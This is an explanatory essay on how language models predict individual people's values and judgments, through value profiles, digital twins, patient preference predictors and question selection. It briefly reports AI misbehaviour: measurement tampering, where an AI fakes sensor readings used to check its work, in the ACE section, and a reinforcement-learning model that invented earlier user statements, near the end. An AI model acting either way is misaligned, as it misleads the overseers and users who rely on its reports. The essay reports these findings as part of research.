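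Training can also move the prior in a chosen direction. When Akata and colleagues fine-tuned a model on smooth functions, its predictions shifted toward those of smooth kernels. A developer could presumably train a model to expect people's values to vary more smoothly or less smoothly, but would first have to know which is right.

### Writing down a person's values

The prior in a prompt is hard to inspect. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, make part of the inference visible by splitting it into two steps:

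1. An encoder, which is a language model, reads some of a person's ratings and writes a list of values and beliefs that could explain them. This list is the value profile. The instructions ask for general beliefs that could apply to other situations, and allow speculation as long as the list is exhaustive.
2. A decoder, which is a second language model, reads the profile and a new question. It predicts the probability of each possible rating without seeing the person's original ratings.

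The researchers used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and two smaller Gemma models as encoders, without further training. They trained the decoder, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, on half of the raters and tested it on the other half. In each test, they compared the decoder's predictions with ratings the encoder had not seen.

To compare profiles with other descriptions of a person, they trained a separate decoder for each type of description and one with no information about the person. The usable information in a description is the amount by which it reduces the average prediction loss:

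usable information = loss without the description − loss with the description

The loss for each rating, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), is −log p, where p is the probability the decoder gave to the person's actual answer. On OpinionQA, a set of answers to American opinion surveys, the loss was 0.987 with no information and 0.870 with a profile from Gemini, so the profile contained 0.117 nats of usable information. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the actual answer rose from 0.37 to 0.42.

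| Information about the person | OpinionQA | Hate speech | Toxicity of chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.128 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Value profile from Gemini | 0.117 | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| The person's own ratings as examples | 0.158 | 0.079 | 0.105 |
| Share of the examples' information that the profile preserved | 74% | 76% | 71% |

The person's own ratings were the most informative, followed by profiles and then demographics. In OpinionQA, however, demographics were slightly more informative than profiles. Its demographics included political ideology, an obvious predictor of answers to political surveys, which provided 0.091 nats on its own. Profiles and demographics together provided 0.158 nats, equivalent to up to 32 of the person's own answers.

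Profiles preserved over 70% of the examples' usable information on all four large data sets. Only one of these, ValuePrism, is about moral judgments, and its "raters" are individual values, rights and duties rather than people. The results are therefore good evidence that a short text can capture much of how people rate opinions and offensive language, but there is less evidence that it can do so for one person's moral judgments.

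The results also depend on the encoder. On the toxicity data, profiles from the two Gemma models made predictions worse than having no information. Several people can also share a profile. Sorensen and colleagues sorted the toxicity raters into two groups with one profile each, which preserved 60% of the information. With eight groups, the shared profiles preserved 93%, more than individual profiles did. Individual profiles may include wrong guesses that a well-chosen shared profile avoids.

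### A profile of Maya

From Maya's four judgments, an encoder might write:

- Reading private messages is acceptable with the writer's consent.
- Being someone's spouse or employer gives no right to read their messages.
- Parents may supervise their children online.

The decoder would probably predict from the third line that the summary of the sixteen-year-old's chats is fine. But the encoder could just as well have written that parents may supervise children who are too young to manage their own affairs, and then the decoder would predict a rating of "wrong". Sorensen and colleagues warn that several sets of values could support the same ratings, and that the encoder may choose one arbitrarily.

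Choosing one rule can also hide uncertainty. Suppose a model that reads the four judgments directly gives the age rule a probability of 0.6 and the capacity rule 0.4, and again assumes that Maya misstates her view one time in twenty. It predicts "fine" with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.59. If the profile contains only the age rule, the decoder predicts "fine" with probability 0.95. If Maya then says the summary is wrong, the loss is 0.89 nats for the model that read the judgments and 3.0 for the decoder. An encoder could avoid this by writing that Maya's exception may depend on either age or maturity.

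A profile also loses any information the encoder leaves out. The profile above doesn't record that all the readers were human, so a decoder given only this text can't infer that Maya has never judged a case with a machine. Some values may also be hard to express in ordinary language. The 70% figure is an average over ratings from the same data sets, so it doesn't show whether the missing information matters most in unfamiliar cases like this one.

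An advantage of the profile is that Maya can read and correct it. If she sees "Parents may supervise their children online", she can add "until they are about twelve", and the prediction should change to match. In Sorensen and colleagues' tests, the predictions usually followed the profile's text. On whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, the model gave "moral" a 92% probability when the profile emphasized individual liberty and "immoral" a 94% probability when it emphasized the collective good. Given two profiles and two sets of predictions, Gemini matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the data set.

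Editing a profile also gives Maya a chance to reconsider. Sorensen and colleagues compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments of particular cases until the two fit together. She might find that she doesn't endorse a principle even though it fits everything she has said. A system could keep her original judgments in the prompt alongside the edited profile, so that details the encoder missed would still be available for new cases.

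## Where do language models' predictions of people's judgments fail?

Maya can correct a profile that misstates her values, but she can't check every prediction a language model makes from it. If a home assistant acts on those predictions, some errors will matter much more than others. Misjudging how strongly she objects to something may do no harm, but a model that misses a detail can predict that she would be fine with something she would think is wrong.

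In 2023, Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's average ratings. That figure may overstate how well the model predicts judgments of new scenarios, because these came from earlier psychology studies and its training text may have included them or very similar sentences.

### Similar words, different verdicts

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the match depends on familiar wording by rewording 30 of the scenarios so that most of the words stayed the same but the meaning changed. In one, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became "to shave him". Each of 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions ten times: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini,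 Llama-3.1-70B, and Centaur, a version of that Llama model fine-tuned on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments.

On the original scenarios, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. Rewording the scenarios changed people's ratings much more than the models'.

| Raters | Correlation between original and reworded scenarios | Average change in rating |
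|---|---|---|
| People | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.83 | 1.25 |

People's average rating changed sign in eight of the 30 pairs, but GPT-4o-mini's never did. The model's errors were large in at least two of the pairs.

| Scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 | 3.9 |
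| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.4 | 3.8 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon in order to win | −2.5 | −3.8 |
| Running on the course in a marathon in order to win | 1.2 | −3.9 |

The result is weaker for Llama and Centaur. Their correlations between the two versions did not differ significantly from people's after Schröder and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. But a second analysis found that the rewording changed these models' ratings differently from people's. On the reworded scenarios, their ratings correlated with people's at only 0.64 and 0.61.

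Some of the new scenarios are also very odd, so the test partly measures how people respond to nonsense. One is about closing an elevator door before an "elderly mosquito" can get in, and people's ratings of it varied widely. But oddness doesn't explain the prediction errors for the prisoners or the marathon, where the new sentence is ordinary.

GPT-4o-mini also gave nearly the same wrong answer about the marathon every time, with a standard deviation of 0.02 over the ten runs. One simple way to detect uncertainty is to repeat a question and see whether the answers differ. An assistant that asked Maya only when its repeated predictions disagreed would not have asked her about a case like this. In her own case, an important difference can change the wording just as little, since "parents read a five-year-old's chats" and "parents read a sixteen-year-old's chats" differ by only one word.

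All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and no one seems to have published a rerun on current ones. Schröder and colleagues note that models have confused opposites less often as they have grown. A current model would very probably distinguish shaving someone from shaming him. But it would also have to predict how much a change in meaning matters to people, which is harder when "five" becomes "sixteen" than when "guilty" becomes "innocent".

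### Changes that should make no difference

A good predictor should also ignore details that don't affect people's verdicts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote each dilemma in several ways without changing the moral conflict. Four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or gave no verdict.

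Trivial edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. This is mostly noise, because the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4–13% of dilemmas when they judged the same text repeatedly. Point-of-view edits changed 24.3% of verdicts. These edits either made the story about "the main person" or kept it in the first person but dropped the forum's jargon.

The order and placement of the instructions mattered even more. Two structured ways of posing the same question led to the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. Agreement may be higher on typical dilemmas, because the sample gave equal weight to four kinds of verdict, including the least stable one, "no one is at fault".

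Some of the sensitivity could be reasonable. A narrator who adds "this isn't the first time I've reacted this way" gives evidence of a pattern, and the models assigned more blame in response. The study also doesn't report how often people change their verdicts when they read a rewritten version. But a prediction about Maya should not depend on who writes the prompt. In a household, the parents may well write it, and they would describe the summary of the sixteen-year-old's chats as a way to keep their child safe.

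*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) put short, morally irrelevant passages before moral questions. The passages described pleasant, neutral or unpleasant experiences, such as a picnic or a foul smell. When one action was clearly right, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, the unpleasant passages made a small Llama model about 30 percentage points less likely to choose it, on average.

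Adding any passage at all caused much of that drop. Compared with neutral passages, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by at most 9 points in any of the four models. Emotional tone mattered much more when a small Gemma model judged other people's everyday behaviour, with unpleasant passages raising the probability of the verdict "wrong" by 53 points compared with neutral ones. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the main tests, showed consistently smaller effects. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made some more sensitive.

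Irrelevant circumstances also affect people. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. But being affected by irrelevant details doesn't make a model better at predicting people. To predict Maya on a bad day, it would have to account for what happened to her rather than respond to an unrelated story in its prompt.

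Together with the reworded scenarios, these results suggest that some models' verdicts depend more on how much the wording changes than on how much the meaning changes. Replacing "wrongfully" with "rightfully" had almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini, whereas retelling a story from another point of view, which changes many more words, often changed the verdict. Schröder and colleagues expect this pattern because they think language models generalize to similar sequences of words and not to similar meanings. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva explain their own result differently, proposing that models treat the narrator's perspective as a clue about the social situation. Both explanations could be true, and the two studies tested mostly different models.

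### From the average person to one person

Predicting one person's judgments is harder, even with examples of that person's choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should get a kidney, then had them predict the person's other decisions. The examples led to little or no systematic improvement in the predictions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples predicted 82.4% of the decisions correctly, or 76.1% when people could also decline to choose. So the examples contained useful information that the language models did not use.

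This comparison favours the fitted network because kidney dilemmas describe every patient by the same few features. The network could not predict what the same person thinks about reading a teenager's chats. A language model can at least produce a prediction, and digital twins are the most ambitious use of this ability so far.

In the largest test of these predictions, Peng, Gui and colleagues (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025) ran 19 preregistered studies with 1,784 Americans who had already answered over 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and background. GPT-4.1 read all of a person's earlier answers, then answered the new questions as that person. The studies covered 164 outcomes, from attitudes toward hiring algorithms to willingness to share a news article.

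The researchers measured accuracy by dividing the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's by the length of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between twins' and people's answers to each question, which measures whether people who give higher answers have twins that do too.

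| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, without a model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The first two accuracies did not differ significantly. The 500 answers improved the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 means the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people (0.197²).

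Two models can be equally accurate even if only one of them predicts how people differ. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that has only their demographics predicts 3 for both, while a model with all their data predicts 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the second model's predictions rank the two people correctly. A twin like the second model might correctly predict that Maya cares more about privacy than her neighbour does, and still be wrong about whether she would accept the summary.

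These low scores have causes besides the language model. A conventional statistical model's correlation also stayed below 0.29, even when the researchers trained it on the same personal data and up to 650 other people's answers to each new question. So 500 answers to standard questionnaires may not reveal much about how someone will answer an unrelated question. The twins' correlation was as high as that of a statistical model trained on about 180 people's answers, although the twins had seen none.

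### Why earlier results looked better

In earlier work on digital twins, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) built twins of about a thousand Americans from two-hour interviews and reported a relative accuracy of 85% on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running opinion survey. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which introduced the panel that Peng and colleagues later used, reported 88%.

Relative accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by the person's own test-retest consistency. In *Twin-2K-500*, the twins were 71.7% accurate and people were about 82% consistent, so relative accuracy was about 88%. The 71.7% is slightly lower than the 74.8% in the larger project, although the questions were different. The later result looks worse mainly because Peng and colleagues compared the twins with models that knew less about each person.

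Dividing a model's accuracy by the person's own consistency is a fair way to allow for answers that nobody could predict, but it doesn't show how well the model would do without personal data. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) gives that baseline for Park and colleagues' twins. Relative accuracy was 0.86 with interviews and survey answers together, and 0.74 with demographics alone. The personal data therefore closed a little under half of the gap between demographics and the person's own consistency (0.12 out of 0.26), a substantial gain, but much smaller than a reader might infer from the 0.86 alone.

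Park and colleagues also reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated it across people for each question. Suppose Maya and a neighbour each rate three practices from 1 (fine) to 7 (wrong), and for each practice a model predicts that both will give the average of their two ratings.

| Practice | Maya | Neighbour | Prediction for both |
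|---|---|---|---|
| An employer reads staff's private email | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Parents read a sixteen-year-old's chats | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| A spam filter scans a message | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

Across the three questions, the predictions correlate at 0.96 with Maya's ratings and 0.98 with the neighbour's. Yet the model doesn't distinguish between the two people, and it misses their disagreement about the teenager. A correlation across questions mostly measures whether the model predicts which practices people in general consider worse.

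Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same contrast when they gave the Twin-2K-500 data to newer models. Correlations were medium to large across questions but mostly below 0.30 across people. In about half of the tasks, the correlations across people were no better than expected from random answers.

Accuracy also depends on whether the questions are new. The early tests used well-known surveys and experiments, and the models may have been trained on text about them. Peng and colleagues tested this with the default effect, people's tendency to keep a preselected option. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but none in a new one.

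Twins also do better when the new questions resemble the old ones. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from a German household survey and tested them on 183 other questions from the same survey. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation across people was 0.59, about three times that in Peng and colleagues' studies. Predicting Maya's view of a home assistant from her views on letters and diaries is probably closer to Peng and colleagues' harder test, because neither she nor most people in the training text have judged such a case.

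### What kinds of errors do twins make?

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins' answers differed systematically from people's.

| Distortion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Too little individuality | The twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes |
| Stereotyping | The average distance from a twin's answer to a demographics-only answer was 0.132 of the scale, compared with 0.252 to the person's own |
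| Uneven representation | Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views |
| Ideological bias | Twins expressed more trust in other people and more favourable views of technology |
| Excess rationality | Twins tended to know the right answer to factual questions and to choose the textbook option |

The twins' lack of individuality resembles shrinkage, in which a hierarchical model moves each person's estimate toward the group average. But a hierarchical model estimates both the average and the amount of shrinkage from data, while the twins' answers move toward the language model's own default, which can be wrong about the group as well. The average twin answer differed from the average human answer by about a third of a standard deviation, which is roughly the error expected from averaging the answers of ten randomly chosen people. This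 may be the most serious of the five distortions for a value learner, because someone with unusual values would get a plausible but generic answer instead of one that reflects their values.

Stereotyping is nearly as serious, and harder for the person to notice. If people of Maya's age and background mostly approve of monitoring teenagers, her twin may approve too, even if its prompt contains several of her objections. The approval would seem to be based on her own views, because the model was given hundreds of her answers.

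The bias toward technology could affect the home assistant directly. The twins rated targeted online advertising as less intrusive on their privacy than the real participants did, and were more willing to accept hiring by algorithm. A twin of Maya may therefore understate her objections when a machine does the reading.

Excess rationality can remove part of a person's morality from their twin, though it seems harmless when the twin only knows more facts than the person. In a well-known scenario about a vaccine that can itself cause harm, about 45% of people typically refuse it, apparently because they consider it worse to cause harm than to allow it. Zhang and Ma report refusal rates between 0.2% and 9.4% for five models' twins. A model may treat this reluctance as a mistake, but it resembles the distinction between doing and allowing that people apply to many moral rules, so leaving it out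 of a prediction means taking a side on whether it is a mistake.

### Do newer models and methods help?

Stronger general models have not clearly made better twins. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 gave the best results overall. The models that Zhang and Ma tested, some of them from 2026, were 67.8% to 72.0% accurate on the original Twin-2K-500 tasks, compared with 71.7% in 2025. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Flash, was better at predicting how people in general go wrong, reproducing 11 of 16 known effects on human reasoning while the others reproduced five to seven, but it was no better at predicting a particular person. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026.

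More data about a person doesn't always help. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four older models people's social media posts and had them answer a personality questionnaire as each person would. The posts did not consistently improve the answers, and longer extracts did not systematically reduce the errors. The models often predicted scores near the middle of the scale for people whose actual scores were very high or very low. Average error can hide this problem because most people score near the middle.

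Selecting the right data looks more promising. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) predicted whether people would buy products at given prices. From 20 people's decisions about 20 products, their system identified two useful tendencies, restraint in spending and a taste for distinctive brands, and learned when each should affect a prediction. The model then received these rules and a person's answers to seven relevant questions instead of the full survey.

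On 30 new people and 20 new products, accuracy rose from 57.3% to 62.3% measured against one wave of the survey, and from 55.8% to 62.6% against another. Larger models that read the whole survey did not do significantly better than the small model given seven answers. But random guessing would get half of these yes-or-no questions right, and people agreed with their own earlier decisions 85% of the time, so most of the gap between the small model's accuracy and people's own consistency remains.

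The rules also applied only to shopping. For Maya, a similar system might learn from her neighbours that views on confidential medical appointments help predict views on monitoring teenagers. This would give it a better inductive bias for monitoring, but it would need enough people's judgments on that subject to learn from.

### Deciding for patients who can't be asked

Medicine has a version of this problem in which a wrong guess can be fatal. When a patient can no longer make decisions, doctors often turn to a relative, who is supposed to decide as the patient would have, a standard called substituted judgment. Relatives and other human proxies misrepresent the patient's wishes in about a third of cases, according to a review cited in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026). Many also find the responsibility very stressful.

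The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would estimate a patient's wishes from surveys of people with similar demographics. A later proposal, the personalized patient preference predictor (P4), would instead fine-tune a language model on the patient's own writing and records. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend the P4 against its critics. They cite a prototype, built with somewhat different methods, that predicted preferences with up to 70.6% accuracy. Its developers consider this equal to or better than typical estimates of human surrogates' accuracy. The margin is small, and the figures come from different people and questions.

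Sim and colleagues report higher agreement, 86.7%, between people and an agent based on GPT-4o. Fifteen people aged 40 or over trained the agent to decide for them about resuscitation. The five scenarios they considered ranged from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life.

The sample is too small to support much. If all 75 decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the agent's accuracy would be about 77% to 93%. But each person made five related decisions. If the agent predicted either all five or none of each person's decisions correctly, there would effectively be only 15 observations, and the interval would be about 62% to 96%, which includes the accuracy of human proxies. Many people probably want resuscitation after a treatable infection but not in their last weeks of life, so an agent that knew nothing about the individual might also have scored well.

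The researchers also measured agreement only after participants had heard the agent's reasoning. In about 12% of cases, the agent opposed a participant's first choice and the participant then adopted its view, according to Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*. If the 86.7% agreement rate includes those cases, the agent matched people's first choices only about 75% of the time. Kenny Choo, one of the researchers, warns against treating 86.7% as a measure of success, because it could reflect "acquiescence, automation bias, or simply an agreeable model".

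Even a large study would have trouble checking predictions for the patients who most need them. Earp and colleagues point out that patients who have lost the capacity to make decisions can't confirm a prediction unless they recover, and by then they may have changed. They argue that human surrogates face the same difficulty, so researchers should compare methods on people who can still answer. That seems right as a way to choose between a relative and a model, but it doesn't show whether a model that is accurate for healthy volunteers is also accurate for seriously ill patients.

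Critics also say that predicting a patient's choice from the choices of similar people doesn't respect the patient's autonomy, even if the prediction is correct, because it ignores the patient's own reasons. The P4 is meant to answer this objection by using personal data. But Peng and colleagues' digital twins were given a great deal of personal data and still gave answers similar to those of models given only demographics. Fine-tuning on a patient's writing might work better than putting survey answers in a prompt, but developers would have to show that the predictions depend on what is distinctive about the patient.

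A patient's social media posts may not express what they would want from a doctor, because people write posts for an audience. Private messages may be more candid, but they also contain what friends and relatives wrote in confidence. The patient could consent in advance to the use of their own words, but not on behalf of the people who wrote to them.

Some critics fear that a predictor would damage family relationships by taking over a decision that relatives should make, but Earp and colleagues think it could relieve relatives who would otherwise have to guess alone. The effect may depend on whether the family treats the prediction as advice or as the final decision.

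Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the proposal faces a dilemma. If Maya, for example, once wrote that she would never want to live on a ventilator, her family could read this for themselves. If she wrote nothing relevant, a model has to fill the gap with what other people want, as a population-level predictor does. A defender could reply that useful evidence is often scattered through years of messages that no relative would have time to read. But the interviews in Su and colleagues' study very rarely touched on the situations people later had to judge, so there may often be little useful evidence to find.

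A model might be more useful while the patient can still answer. Earp and colleagues discuss letting a P4 draft an advance directive, a document that records someone's wishes about future treatment, for the person to edit. The patient could then correct guesses that nobody would be able to check later. But the draft could also influence the patient. One participant in the resuscitation study said the agent gave her "words to describe what I'm feeling", and someone who adopts a model's wording may also adopt the position it expresses.

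## What should a learner do when several generalizations fit?

A home assistant can usually ask Maya before it summarizes the sixteen-year-old's chats. It could also keep considering both the age rule and the capacity rule, or choose an action that does little harm under either. Each of these responses requires the learner to detect that more than one generalization fits. Ordinary training doesn't reveal this, because a neural network normally learns only one way to generalize. Training several networks separately often doesn't help, since they tend to learn the same easy feature.

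### Training predictors to disagree

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) give the example of a classifier that learns from photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. It could learn to recognize the animal or the background, and either would fit every photograph. Their method, DivDis, also needs unlabelled photographs from the setting where the classifier will work, including some of cows on sand. It has two stages:

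1. Train one network with several outputs, called heads. Every head must label the known photographs correctly, but training also pushes the heads' predictions on the unlabelled photographs to be statistically independent of one another.
2. Find the unlabelled photographs on which the heads disagree most, ask a person to label a few of them, and keep the head that gets the most right.

The first stage minimizes

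errors on labelled cases + λ₁ × mutual information between heads + λ₂ × imbalance

Mutual information measures how much one head's prediction reveals about another's. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because a head could use the same feature as another and reverse every answer. Such a pair has high mutual information. An animal head and a background head have zero mutual information if all four combinations of animal and background are equally common. The imbalance term discourages a head from giving nearly every new case the same label, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two penalties.

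Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of birds. In the labelled set, every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land. DivDis was 82.4% accurate on the combination of bird and background that it handled worst. Two separately trained networks with the same selection step reached 36.0%, so the gain came from training the heads to disagree. DivDis also did better with four labels from the new setting than two other methods did with 128.

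A person can sometimes choose a head without labelling any new examples. In another test, each example combined a handwritten digit with a picture of a vehicle, and maps of the pixels important to each head showed whether it relied on the digit or the vehicle. Similarly, a learner could show Maya the age rule and the capacity rule and let her choose.

With Maya's cases, though, training the heads to be independent could push them away from the rules they should represent. Suppose a learner has 1,000 unlabelled privacy cases, of which 50 concern older minors, and each rule permits about half of the 1,000. The two rules disagree on only 5% of the cases, but two independent heads that each permit half would disagree on 50%.

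In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) address this problem with ACE, an algorithm for concept extrapolation that trains the heads to disagree only on the new cases where they already disagree most. The designer sets the minimum share of new cases on which the heads should disagree. Across six datasets, a minimum of 10% worked best when the true share was 10%. A minimum of 50% worked best when the true share was at least 50%, but it worked poorly when the share was lower. Even the 10% minimum would be too high for Maya's 5%, forcing the heads to disagree on 50 cases where the two rules agree.

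ACE is the algorithm behind the agent that learned to go for the coin in *CoinRun*. Daniels and colleagues also applied it to measurement tampering, in which an AI may fake the sensor readings that people use to check its work. In trusted training data, "the diamond is in the vault" and "the sensors report that the diamond is in the vault" are always both true or both false, so a classifier could learn either. In the vault test, ACE came within one percentage point of the best method at distinguishing real successes from fake ones. The best method also used information about how individual sensors disagreed, which ACE did not have.

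Disagreement alone doesn't ensure that a head has learned the intended concept. Daniels and colleagues warn that heads may disagree because of unrelated features. For example, one head might separate Maya's new cases by message length, and the learner would then use her answers to a few questions to choose between two bad predictors.

More recent work on language models has had mixed results. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ways to get accurate judgments from a model when people can't supply reliable labels. Most methods found the most conspicuous feature in the data, even when the prompt clearly asked for another. When the task was to tell true political statements from false ones, many methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Combining several classifiers avoided this error there,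 but a similar error remained in a test on online comments.

### Which question should the learner ask?

A question is useful if its answer is likely to distinguish between the hypotheses. The usual measure is expected information gain, which the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956, according to *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026). It uses entropy, H, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the learner is certain and 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely:

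expected information gain = H(hypotheses) − expected H(hypotheses after the answer)

Suppose the learner gives the age rule a probability of 0.7 and the capacity rule 0.3, and Maya misstates her view one time in twenty. Its uncertainty about the rules is 0.88 bits. The learner asks Maya whether parents may read a sixteen-year-old's chats without permission. If she says this is fine, which has a probability of 0.68, the age rule's probability rises to 0.98 and 0.15 bits remain. If she says it is wrong, the capacity rule's probability rises to 0.89 and 0.50 bits remain. The expected remaining uncertainty is 0.68 × 0.15 + 0.32 × 0.50, or 0.26 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.62 bits.

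| Question to Maya | Chance of "yes" under the age rule | Chance of "yes" under the capacity rule | Uncertainty about her answer | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May parents read a sixteen-year-old's chats? | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 bits | 0.62 bits |
| May an employer read staff's private chats? | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.29 bits | 0 |
| Do you prefer phone calls to email? | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0 |

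A learner that asked the question whose answer it found hardest to predict would ask about phone calls. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with the game of 20 Questions. It is hard to predict whether a mystery person prefers thrash metal to death metal, but it would still be hard if we knew who the person was, so the answer rules out few candidates.

### Interviews by language models

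A language model can invent its own questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people for up to five minutes, then predict their answers to new questions. The study had 388 participants and covered three subjects: which articles a person would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. The model posed specific cases, yes-or-no questions or open-ended questions, depending on the group. Other participants described their preferences in writing or, for the articles only, labelled examples.

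For the articles, open-ended questions led to significantly better predictions than asking people to label examples, whether the examples were random or chosen for variety. Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions on all three subjects, though the study was too small to establish this for the moral questions. People generally found the interviews less demanding than writing a description. A specific case can also reveal an exception that the person forgot to mention. For example, one participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu".

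Models don't always ask enough questions when they can. *PrefDisco* (2025) reports that models asked an average of 1.48 questions when they had up to five turns, and that 29.0% of their attempts to personalize an answer did worse than a generic answer. The main difficulty seems to be eliciting people's preferences. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), success rates often approached 100% when users volunteered their preferences, which people rarely do in ordinary use.

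Knowing how preferences vary across people helps a learner choose questions. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system with about 12,000 parameters that first learned which preferences tend to go together, such as wanting detailed explanations and wanting worked examples. It then used Bayes' rule to choose five questions for each new user. Its answers matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for an 8-billion-parameter model that learned to ask questions by reinforcement learning. But the users were simulated, and the preferences concerned styles of explanation. Li and colleagues had found that GPT-4 could simulate people's answers well for articles and email addresses but not for moral questions, so real interviews about values could turn out differently.

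In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) used real survey answers about religion, politics, ethics and other subjects from 848 people in the United States and Britain. Their system chooses the question whose answer should reveal most about a person's other answers, and stops when no remaining question is likely to reveal much. It stopped after about 8 of 131 questions on average, and kept 93.5% of the accuracy gained from a person's full set of answers. The standard adaptive questionnaire kept 42.2% with its best stopping rule. The gap between the two was only 1.65 percentage points of accuracy, which suggests that the full set of answers improved accuracy by only about three points in this test.

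On a second survey, the system kept 62.5% of the improvement after a quarter of the questions. The overall effect was positive, but accuracy fell by 3.7 points on questions where the person held the majority view. Xu and colleagues suggest asking more questions of people whose answers don't fit the usual pattern, which their system doesn't yet do. They leave open whether a profile built from survey answers would work for concrete dilemmas like Maya's.

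### When questions shape the answers

Questions can change what they are meant to measure. Maya may well say yes if the assistant asks whether parents should be able to keep a sixteen-year-old safe online, but she may say no if it asks whether parents should receive reports on a teenager's private conversations. The choice of subject matters too. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) describes simulations of how language models' different tendencies in seeking information affect how an interview unfolds. One model might ask Maya mostly about safety and another mostly about trust, and each would form a different picture of her.

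Li and colleagues checked whether their interviews had changed people's preferences. For each test question, they compared the share of interviewed people who answered "yes" with the share among people who had written a description instead, and found no shift. This is reassuring, but the comparison could miss changes in opposite directions that cancel out. Writing a description may also have changed people's views.

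Training a model to ask good questions can create a worse problem by teaching it to misreport what the user said. When Bose and colleagues used simulated users who elaborated on their answers, the model trained by reinforcement learning began to invent earlier statements by the user, and the simulated users accepted them. Maya would probably notice an invented quotation, but she might accept a slightly distorted summary of her own words.

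### Acting under uncertainty

Even a good question takes some of the person's time and attention. With the same stakes as in the earlier example, suppose that sending a summary Maya accepts adds 1, sending one she objects to subtracts 10, and asking her subtracts 0.5. She accepts the summary if the age rule is right and objects if the capacity rule is right. If the learner asks, she answers correctly and it does as she says.

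| Action | Age rule is right | Capacity rule is right | Expected value if the age rule has a probability of 0.70 | Expected value if it has a probability of 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the summary | +1 | −10 | −2.30 | +0.78 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask Maya first | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.20 | +0.48 |

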